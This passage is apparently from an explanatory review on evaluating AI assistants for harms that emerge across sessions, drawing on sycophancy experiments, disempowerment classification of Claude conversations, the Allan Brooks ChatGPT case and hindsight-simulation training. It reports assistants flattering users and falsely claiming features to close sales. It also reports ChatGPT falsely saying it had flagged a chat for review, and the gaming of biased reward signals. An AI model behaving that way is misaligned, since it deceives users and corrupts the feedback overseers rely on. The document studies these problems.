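Reading seems to take most of a rater's time. In the experiment by Finch and colleagues, raters took a median of 2.8 minutes to score a whole conversation on all eight qualities, and 19.9 minutes to score every chatbot message on them. Scoring messages required eight passes through the conversation because raters scored one quality at a time. Each pass took about 2.5 minutes and produced around 15 scores, so it took about as long as giving the whole conversation its eight scores. Comparing two conversations took 4.4 minutes, and answering the recommended set of yes-or-no questions took 15.2.

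Holding a conversation takes longer than judging one. In *Spot The Bot* (2020), raters needed about 25 seconds to judge a short conversation between two chatbots, while people took two and a half to four minutes to chat with a chatbot themselves. The students in Finch and colleagues' study took about eight minutes per conversation. Chatting adds to the time needed for conversation-level labels because each new assistant needs new conversations. Smith and colleagues' workers spent about 1.5 minutes on each choice between replies, including their part in the conversation and a written reason.

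Developers can reduce the work of judging small units by labeling only some of them. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of each summary's clauses, the resulting ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking based on all clauses (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). Labeling fewer clauses also led to more variation between annotators. This approach works for scoring a system, but training on each clause would require labeling all of them.

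The time a judgment takes can depend more on how hard the behavior is to check than on its length. Mathematicians labeling olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues needed about 16 minutes per step, while annotators in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on an entire agent run in an industrial setting, with a model's assessment already attached. In *Counsel* (2026), people took about 20 minutes per customer service run and 30 minutes per data analysis run to check errors that AI judges had flagged. At that pace, a rater could review 16 to 24 runs in an eight-hour day, compared with about 170 of Finch and colleagues' conversations at one overall reading each.

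## Which harms appear only across sessions?

A rater could spend a whole day on one of Ruth's conversations and still not know whether she and Tess are friends now. Closer reading doesn't help when the evidence lies elsewhere. Harms that come to light after a session differ in where that evidence is:

- *Late-recognized harm* is present in the session, but the user notices it only afterward. For example, the assistant says that Tess's answer sounds defensive, and Ruth learns a month later that Tess was trying to apologize. A careful outsider might have questioned the reading on the same day.
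- *Accumulating harm* comes from sessions that are each acceptable. One reply that takes Ruth's side may be fine. Several in three weeks may leave her certain of a story she has never tested on anyone.
- *Harm outside the chat* falls on something the transcript doesn't contain, such as the friendship itself, or on Tess, who never used the assistant.

A single case can involve all three kinds of harm, but each has to be judged differently. A better-informed rater may be enough to judge late-recognized harm. Raters need a record that links the sessions to judge accumulating harm, and information from the user's life to judge harm outside the chat.

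### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on repeated use. It reports a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Participants with an assistant were to hold 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with different instructions, and none remembered earlier conversations.

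The sycophantic assistant got the best ratings after each session. Its users felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and were more inclined to act on the advice. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen it over the other two.

The surveys about the rest of participants' lives gave different results. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, so 0.20 means the groups differ by a fifth of the usual spread between people.

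| Measure | Result in the sycophantic group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social contact | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
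| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |

The drop in satisfaction is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The finding is also less secure than a main result, because Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for advice from people over the AI showed a significant effect. About 16% of participants with an assistant didn't complete all 12 sessions, although dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups.

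The topics may have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do damage. But the effect could also be larger in ordinary use, since the study lasted only three weeks and many commercial assistants remember their users.

Ibrahim and colleagues think an agreeable assistant makes friends less satisfying because people start to compare the two. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The researchers randomized which assistant participants used but not how understood they felt, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

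The experiment is better evidence of harm outside the chat than of harm that accumulates across sessions. The shift toward the AI as a source of advice appeared early and then persisted, rather than building slowly. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. In the three-week experiment, the only post-session rating that rose over time was how understood participants felt by the AI.

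An outside rater could have seen part of the problem in the transcripts, since the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. But the transcripts don't show how satisfied users were with their friends, and one user's answer to that question would mostly reflect the rest of that person's life rather than the assistant's influence. The effect is small, so finding it requires comparing many users. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 390 people in each group.

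### What one conversation already changes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured effects right after a single conversation. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an assistant for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

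Someone with no stake in the quarrel can see much of this harm within the session. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 AI models 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault. The readers had reached their verdict without a follow-up weeks later. The researchers also found that the sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A rater could check for this in Ruth's first conversation.

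The live experiment measured intentions about past, fairly minor conflicts. It did not measure whether people who felt less like apologizing went on to lose friends.

In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The choice of comparison may explain why this result differs from that of a companion experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where participants read replies to written scenarios. Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutrality, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a reply that sided with the Reddit readers against the user. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found could therefore come from the benefit of being challenged rather than the harm of agreement. If so, raters who only penalize flattery would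 produce a neutral assistant and miss that benefit.

### Four weeks of daily use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

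The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. At equal usage, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A single well-being score could hide these opposing effects. Both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, although these advantages faded with heavy use.

More worryingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less and were more dependent on it. The analysis adjusted for how lonely, sociable and dependent they had been earlier, so the pattern isn't simply due to lonely people talking to chatbots more. But participants chose how much to use it, and a bad month might make someone both lonelier and more likely to spend time chatting.

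The study also had no group without a chatbot. With usage held constant, participants across all conditions became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The study gives good evidence about voices and topics, but it can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness or whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

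### A million and a half conversations, one at a time

Experiments can follow people for weeks, but they involve few people and artificial schedules. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, with language models classifying 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really the user's own, or with actions that go against the user's values. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

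| Form | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild forms were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was also concentrated in conversations like Ruth's. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

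These rates are approximate. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not seem to be their own, typically sending a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted. Some came back to say that they had regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". Ruth could come to regret her farewell message to Tess in the same way. These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to that conversation to mention it.

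A second sample covers more than 500,000 interactions with user ratings, which can serve as training labels. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three forms of disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgments, and often regretted it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief.

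This reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifier often identified a misguided action by the user's expression of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will give worse ratings. The continued approval from users with false beliefs is more informative, since someone who still believes in a conspiracy theory has nothing to regret. Waiting a few weeks before asking for a rating could therefore miss many false beliefs, though it would catch some bad messages.

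The ratings are also limited because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model had the same preference as the users. From 3,600 invented conversations, they selected the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies and sampled 32 replies to each. A standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best reply from larger and larger sets of these samples. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the sets grew, so the model neither strongly favored such replies nor corrected for them. The AI grader sometimes classified very similar replies differently, and this noise could have hidden a weak preference.

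The classifier processed each transcript separately, for privacy reasons, and this is the greatest limitation for questions about time. Several severity levels depend on repetition. For example, a user who "regularly" asks the assistant for moral verdicts counts as moderate, and one who asks occasionally counts as mild. Ruth asks for one judgment or one draft per conversation, so the classifier might rate her as mild four times, although someone who read all four conversations could reasonably choose a higher level.

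Rates per conversation also don't show how many people are affected. A thousand severe conversations could come from a thousand people with one each or from fifty people with twenty each. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated cases to compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it. If Ruth breaks with Tess over a misreading, the two are no longer speaking when Ruth begins her next conversation. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns, and that studying each user's conversations together could help.

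### Can small warning signs add up?

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, started a conversation with ChatGPT on May 6, 2025, about a week after OpenAI began withdrawing its overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. He has since sued OpenAI, as Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine*.

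Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he describes running them through automatic classifiers that OpenAI developed with researchers at MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and affirmation of his uniqueness in more than 90%.

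One message that calls an idea original is weak evidence of a delusional spiral, since the idea may be original. A count of such messages is stronger evidence. Suppose the classifier flags 40% of the messages that an ordinary user receives (an invented figure) and 85% of those in a delusional spiral. A single flag is then only about twice as likely in a spiral. Over 20 messages, an ordinary user would receive 8 flagged messages on average, and a user in a spiral would receive 17. An alarm set at 13 flags would go off for more than 99% of users in a spiral and about 2% of ordinary users.

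That 2% matters because spirals are rare. If one user in a thousand is in a spiral, only about one alarm in 22 would be genuine. Requiring 65 flags in 100 messages before raising an alarm would remove nearly all the errors, but only if each flag were independent of the others. In practice, some harmless users, such as a novelist whose assistant praises every chapter, would receive many flags for months, and counting more of their messages would make a false alarm more likely.

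A developer therefore needs to know how flags are distributed among ordinary heavy users, and the Brooks transcripts can't show that. The larger collection in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) can't show it either. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages met the researchers' criteria for sycophancy, but the study had no comparison group of unharmed users. Moore and colleagues warn that their categories describe these logs and can't be used to tell delusional logs from others.

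They also found that the language model applying the flags agreed moderately with the human majority (a kappa of 0.57), about as well as the human raters agreed with one another (0.61). People confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that the model had flagged for users' violent thoughts. Adding up thousands of flags wouldn't correct a consistent mistake, such as taking role-play for sincere belief.

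Making each flag more accurate is a different task from adding flags up over time. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an evaluator that judges the dialogue so far five times and pools the results to detect unhealthy attachment. The evaluator sometimes flagged a dialogue at the user's first message, but an AI model wrote all 30 test dialogues. Pooling five readings of the same text also can't reveal a change from one week to the next.

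Totals also discard the order of events. Two users might each have 20 flagged messages over four weeks, but if one has 2, 4, 6 and 8 per week and the other has 8, 6, 4 and 2, only the first is getting worse. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a single session in which a user refers to depressive thoughts from a trend in such references across sessions. They argue that the trend gives a more complete picture of the risk.

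Brooks's case didn't require such subtle methods. More than 85% of messages were flagged, so a sample from almost any day would probably have looked alarming. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

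Reporting the problem to OpenAI's staff also failed. When Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the severe psychological effect on him. His message gave them a user's own judgment of weeks of behavior, with excerpts attached. According to Adler, they first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

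Ruth's case is harder to detect than Brooks's because the main evidence is what the assistant left out. A classifier for excessive agreement might find nothing in a polite draft or a balanced reply about a dinner. It would be more useful to count how often the assistant raised Tess's point of view across all four conversations. Leaving it out once means little, but leaving it out of four conversations about the same quarrel suggests a pattern. To do this count, the developer would have to link Ruth's private conversations and analyze them together, which would reduce her privacy even if no person read them.

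### What if people prefer to defer?

Some of what these studies count as a risk may be what users want. People often leave decisions to doctors, lawyers and more experienced friends. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Ruth may have thought about Tess for weeks and only want help with the wording. An assistant that questioned her each time would be putting its developer's idea of friendship ahead of hers. Anthropic also stresses that users sought these judgments and scripts, and that Claude wasn't pushing them in a certain direction.

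Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues seems to support this view. In it, 500 participants had three-turn conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But they made this choice without any experience of longer use. Those who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

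A fairer test would tell people the longer experiment's results before they choose an assistant. If most still preferred the agreeable one, they might be knowingly accepting a loss of 0.19 points in satisfaction with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings about such effects change what people choose.

Researchers could randomly assign people who want a message drafted to an assistant that writes it on request or one that first asks what they want to say. Months later, the researchers could show participants their transcripts and ask which assistant they would have wanted. If people who received immediate drafts regretted their messages no more often than the other group, the case for deference would be much stronger. If they liked the drafts at first but later regretted them more often, their early approval would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

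A user's later approval can't always show whether the assistant did harm, because the assistant may have changed the beliefs behind that approval. A user who still believes a false story about a friend may be grateful for the advice to end the friendship. When the judgment depends on facts, someone has to check them independently of the user's satisfaction.

People could also decide in advance how much they want to be challenged. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional mode in which users choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. The assistant would explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This choice would be better evidence than a thumbs-up after a pleasant reply that a user wants the assistant to defer, although people may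 choose differently when calm than during a quarrel.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Ruth can accept some risk to her own happiness in return for an easy conversation, but she can't accept a risk to Tess's happiness on Tess's behalf. Anderson and colleagues point out that training for the user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible.

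## Can later outcomes serve as the training signal?

Two months after her last conversation with the assistant, Ruth could tell the developer whether she and Tess are speaking and whether she regrets the farewell message. Training on such outcomes would stop rewarding pleasant replies that lead to bad decisions. But the developer would have to wait for each answer, and other events in Ruth's life could also have affected the outcome. Researchers have therefore also tried to simulate the outcome, predict it from early signs, and have an overseer forecast it.

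### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

Since a reply can influence a rater's guess about what it will lead to, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to relieve the rater of the guessing. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater sees the result before judging. They distinguish two quantities:

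foresight value = average utility of the outcomes the person expects after the conversation

hindsight value = average utility of the outcomes a separate world model predicts

Utility is how good an outcome is for the person, given what they want. The assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the world model predicts outcomes without access to the conversation.

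Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on shopping. A simulated customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the shop offers three. The assistant sees a table of prices and features, some of which the table leaves unspecified, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one of the products or leaves. The utility of the visit is:

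- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one test case, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, and a third, at $1,010, has no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 television scores 1, and buying the $1,860 one scores about 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

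Suppose a customer who hears such a claim is 90% sure it is true. Ignoring price, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while an honest answer that sends the customer away has a value of 0. If the television doesn't have 8K resolution, the hindsight value of buying it is −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

For training, a large language model played a customer who visited two shops and said which had the better service. The table gives results for one 7-billion-parameter assistant, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

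| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the assistant nearly always pleased its customers, although on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback removed most of the deception, but utility was still modest at 0.18. If a feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, at least one of three products is suitable about 70% of the time, so an ideal assistant would score about 0.7.

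Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, half with each. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a menu, and read answers the assistant had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

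| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differed by 0.05, which is well within chance, so a developer who had only those ratings would have no reason to prefer either assistant. A few minutes later, the ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that the timing of a judgment can matter a lot, even when the judge, the conversation and the rating scale stay the same.

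However, the outcome was unusually easy to judge. The study took about five minutes, nobody kept a real television, and one fact settled whether the purchase was a mistake. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If an assistant wrongly told a customer that no product was suitable, the customer would miss a good purchase and never find out. Similarly, if the assistant talked Ruth out of the dinner, she couldn't know how the evening would have gone.

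### Does a wrong simulation still remove the incentive to deceive?

A simulated outcome may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the method still works because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant "has no incentive to distort them". The results with the smaller simulator support this, since true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 even though that simulator predicted outcomes less accurately.

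Random errors are indeed fairly harmless. Suppose the simulator is wrong about whether a product is suitable with probability e, whatever the assistant has said. Persuading a customer to buy an unsuitable product then earns, on average,

(1 − e) × (−1) + e × 1 = −1 + 2e

At an error rate of 20%, this comes to −0.6, which is still worse than the 0 for an honest answer. Lying does better than honesty only when the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

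Errors that lean one way are more dangerous. The reward for a reply depends on what the user does after reading it:

reward = sum over the user's possible actions of (chance of the action after this reply × simulated value of the action)

A lie can change which action the user takes, even though it can't change the action's simulated value. Suppose a simulator overrates ending friendships, perhaps because people often write about their relief soon afterward. It assigns 0.6 to ending a friendship and 0.4 to trying to repair it, while the true values are −0.5 and 0.5.

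| Assistant's reading of Tess's message | Chance that Ruth ends the friendship | Simulated reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Falsely hostile | 70% | 0.54 | −0.20 |

Training would favor the false reading, so the claim by Liang and colleagues holds only in a narrow sense. The assistant gains nothing by making an outcome look better than the simulator predicts, but it can still gain by deceiving the user into an action that the simulator overrates.

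Keeping the simulator independent of the conversation is also harder outside a shop. The product table contains everything the simulator needs to know about a television. But nearly everything the developer knows about Tess comes from what Ruth has written, and Ruth's later messages respond to the assistant's earlier ones. The simulator therefore has little to work with unless it uses the conversation, and using it means the assistant can influence the simulator's predictions.

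The shopping task also fixes what the customer wants, and the theory behind the method assumes that preferences don't change. But advice can change them. For example, an assistant might persuade Ruth that peace of mind matters more than old friends.

Finally, the simulation has to run long enough to show most of an outcome's value, which takes longer for a friendship than for a purchase. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight approaches the full value of an outcome as it covers more time. In their proof, each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and hindsight covering N further steps misses at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If γ is 0.95 per week, eight weeks of hindsight can miss up to 63% of that difference, and a year can miss up to about 7%.

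Current simulators are least reliable over these longer spans. Mitchell and colleagues point out that simulated users drift into unrealistic scenarios over time, and that simulations can't reveal new kinds of harm that are absent from the model's training data. The check on realism in the shopping work was also small, covering only ten scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten, which is encouraging, but this would still happen about 5% of the time if the true agreement rate were only 74%.

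Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect need a more adaptive simulation, and that people value the same outcome differently. But they also found that an assistant trained only on shopping became more truthful on general tests, so the benefits may extend beyond the situations the developer can simulate well.

### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer could ask Ruth about her life instead of simulating it. Anderson and colleagues propose optional follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate assistants, then to train them after validating the questions.

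The delay is a problem even if everyone answers. By the time Ruth replies, the developer may have replaced the model she used. In the experiments with simulated lessons, labels based on how an older model finished the lesson became misleading as training changed the model. Labels that take two months to arrive would be more likely to mislead in this way.

It is also hard to tell what caused an outcome. To look for the later effects of a single reply, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, sampled one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users and had human reviewers judge whether the assistant's reply had helped (*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, 2023). Users who received an unhelpful reply were less likely to come back soon. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours, was consistently significant only between 8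 and 65 hours, and had faded after about a week.

Nobody had randomly assigned the unhelpful replies. People who make difficult requests may receive more unhelpful replies and also differ in how often they use the assistant, a problem called *confounding*. Xiu and colleagues adjusted for the device, the kind of request, previous activity and other factors, but they had to assume that nothing else affected both the quality of the reply and whether the user returned. Confounding would be worse for Ruth's kind of problem. People whose friendships are failing probably ask for more advice about friends, so heavy use and broken friendships would go together even if the advice were excellent.

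Random assignment solves this problem but creates others. Mitchell and colleagues note that people drop out of long trials and may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Logs of ordinary use capture more natural behavior, but they aren't enough on their own to establish what caused an outcome.

Dropout can bias the answers as well as reduce their number. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied. When the developer sends a survey, all 600 are still active, but only 280 of the 400 dissatisfied users are. If everyone still active responds, measured satisfaction is 68% instead of 60%. Xiu and colleagues derive a formula that gives the same result. A reward based on such surveys could favor an assistant for driving dissatisfied users away, since two assistants that satisfied the same share of users would score differently if only one of them lost dissatisfied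 users before the survey.

People who stay may also have lowered their expectations. In the same study, new users' requests were at first more unusual in wording and subject than existing users' requests, but became more like them over the following months. Some people with unusual requests left, and others seem to have learned what the assistant could handle. So a user's later satisfaction can rise because the user asks for less.

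The answers are private, and Ruth's also concern Tess. Mitchell and colleagues suggest methods such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before the company receives it. For example, if the survey software replaces half of all yes-or-no answers with coin flips, no single answer reveals much. But the measured difference between two groups also shrinks by half, so the developer needs about four times as many people to detect it.

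### How many people does it take?

In the three-week experiment on sycophantic assistants, the effect on satisfaction with social contact was about 0.2 standard deviations. To plan a trial that could detect such a difference, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of finding a real effect, called 80% *power*. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

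n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.2, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, or about 390 people per group.

| What the developer wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| The gap in hindsight ratings in the shopping study (d of about 0.79) | 25 |
| An effect of 0.2, everyone answers | 392 |
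| An effect of 0.2, 16% drop out | 467 |
| An effect of 0.2, one person in ten answers | 3,920 |
| An effect of 0.1, everyone answers | 1,568 |
| One-twelfth of an effect of 0.2, everyone answers | 56,448 |

The rows with missing answers assume that people drop out at random. The last row applies when a developer wants to credit one conversation instead of a whole assistant. If 12 conversations contribute equally to an effect of 0.2, each contributes about 0.017. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect 12 times smaller requires a sample 144 times as large.

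A company with millions of users could easily run a trial with 390 people per group to learn which of two finished assistants is better for people by this measure. Training requires scoring a great many separate replies, which is much harder.

Suppose the developer instead paired users, one from each assistant, and labeled the assistant with the more satisfied user as preferred. With an effect of 0.2, the better assistant would be preferred in only 56% of pairs. The other 44% of labels would be wrong, so the developer would need about 80 times as many labels as with an error-free judge. Outcomes are therefore much more practical for choosing between versions than for teaching a model what to say.

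Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to bridge this gap. The most demanding is to compare whole series of conversations by how they ended, for example with more clarity or less regret. An easier way is to train a value function on eventual outcomes and use its estimates as rewards along the way. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective. Raters can score these immediately, but researchers first have to show that the features lead to better outcomes.

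They also answer the objection that real outcomes are too noisy and private to use. Developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which affects people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. That is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it doesn't make the measurements precise enough to reward individual replies.

### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

Medical researchers have long predicted late outcomes from early ones. In studies of chronic disease, they may use an early measurement in place of survival, which takes years to observe. *Model-free Approach to Evaluate a Censored Intermediate Outcome as a Surrogate* (2024) warns that such a measurement can suggest a benefit where there is none or hide a real one.

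Online companies have a similar problem because their experiments often last only days. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on lessons from industry, defines a *surrogate index* as a prediction of the long-run outcome based on early measurements and background information. The simplest version uses the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect.

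For quarrels like Ruth's, an index might use whether people write to their friend within a week to predict whether they will still be friends three months later. Suppose older data show that 70% of those who write are still friends at three months, compared with 40% of those who don't. If a new assistant raises the share who write from 50% to 60%, researchers can predict, without waiting three months, that the share of surviving friendships will rise from 55% to 58%.

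The prediction needs what researchers call the *surrogacy condition*. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) traces it to work by Prentice in 1989. Once the early measurements and people's background are known, knowing which treatment someone received must tell us nothing more about the late outcome. In other words, the stand-in must carry the whole effect. The new assistant violates the condition if it gets more people to write by drafting angrier messages:

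| | Write within a week | Still friends if they write | Still friends if they don't | Still friends overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| New assistant, as the index predicts | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| New assistant, with angrier messages | 60% | 50% | 40% | 46% |

The last two rows have the same early measurement, but the assistant saves friendships in one and ends them in the other.

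The prediction can also fail without any angry messages. People who write within a week may already have been closer friends. If writing has no effect, getting more people to write won't save any friendships. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such confounding leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects. Confounding can also contribute to a *surrogate paradox*, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

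The condition is more plausible if the developer measures more things early, such as whether Ruth writes, how hostile the message is, and whether Tess answers. But the index must also predict the outcome as well for users of the new assistant as for the people in the older data. This is reasonable to assume when a developer makes a small change for unrelated reasons, but doubtful when training uses the index as a reward. Training then reinforces any behavior that raises the early measurements, including behavior that breaks their link with the outcome. A developer who trains on such an index therefore has to keep collecting late outcomes to check it.

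### Why continued use is a poor stand-in

Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is easy to measure and requires no survey. Han and colleagues used it to test whether hearts reflected lasting satisfaction. It is somewhat informative for simple requests, since people in the Apple data were slower to return after an unhelpful reply.

For personal advice, both help and dependence can raise retention. Suppose two assistants each retain half of their users. Of every 50 who return to the first, 40 do so because it helps them and 10 because they have stopped talking to their friends. For the second, the numbers are 20 and 30. Retention is identical, but knowing which assistant someone used still tells us a lot about how that person is doing, which violates the surrogacy condition.

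Help can also reduce retention. If the assistant encourages Ruth to call Tess and the two make up, Ruth has less to discuss and less reason to return than if it had kept the quarrel going. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about companies, whose retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less.

A conversion factor can't fix this, because the relationship is positive for some users and negative for others. Asking users whether the problem is solved, or whether they have talked to anyone else about it, could help. But the developer would then be relying on those answers to distinguish help from dependence, and retention would add little. Retention is still useful as a warning, since a sharp fall suggests that something is wrong, but a rise is not evidence that users are better off.

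### Judging far ahead while optimizing one step

Suppose a developer found a reliable measure of how users are doing after a month and trained the assistant to maximize it over that month. The worry that Uesato and colleagues raised about training on overall satisfaction would apply here too, and the assistant would have a whole month to influence the result. It could change whom Ruth compares it with, what she expects from her friends, or whether she is still around to answer the survey.

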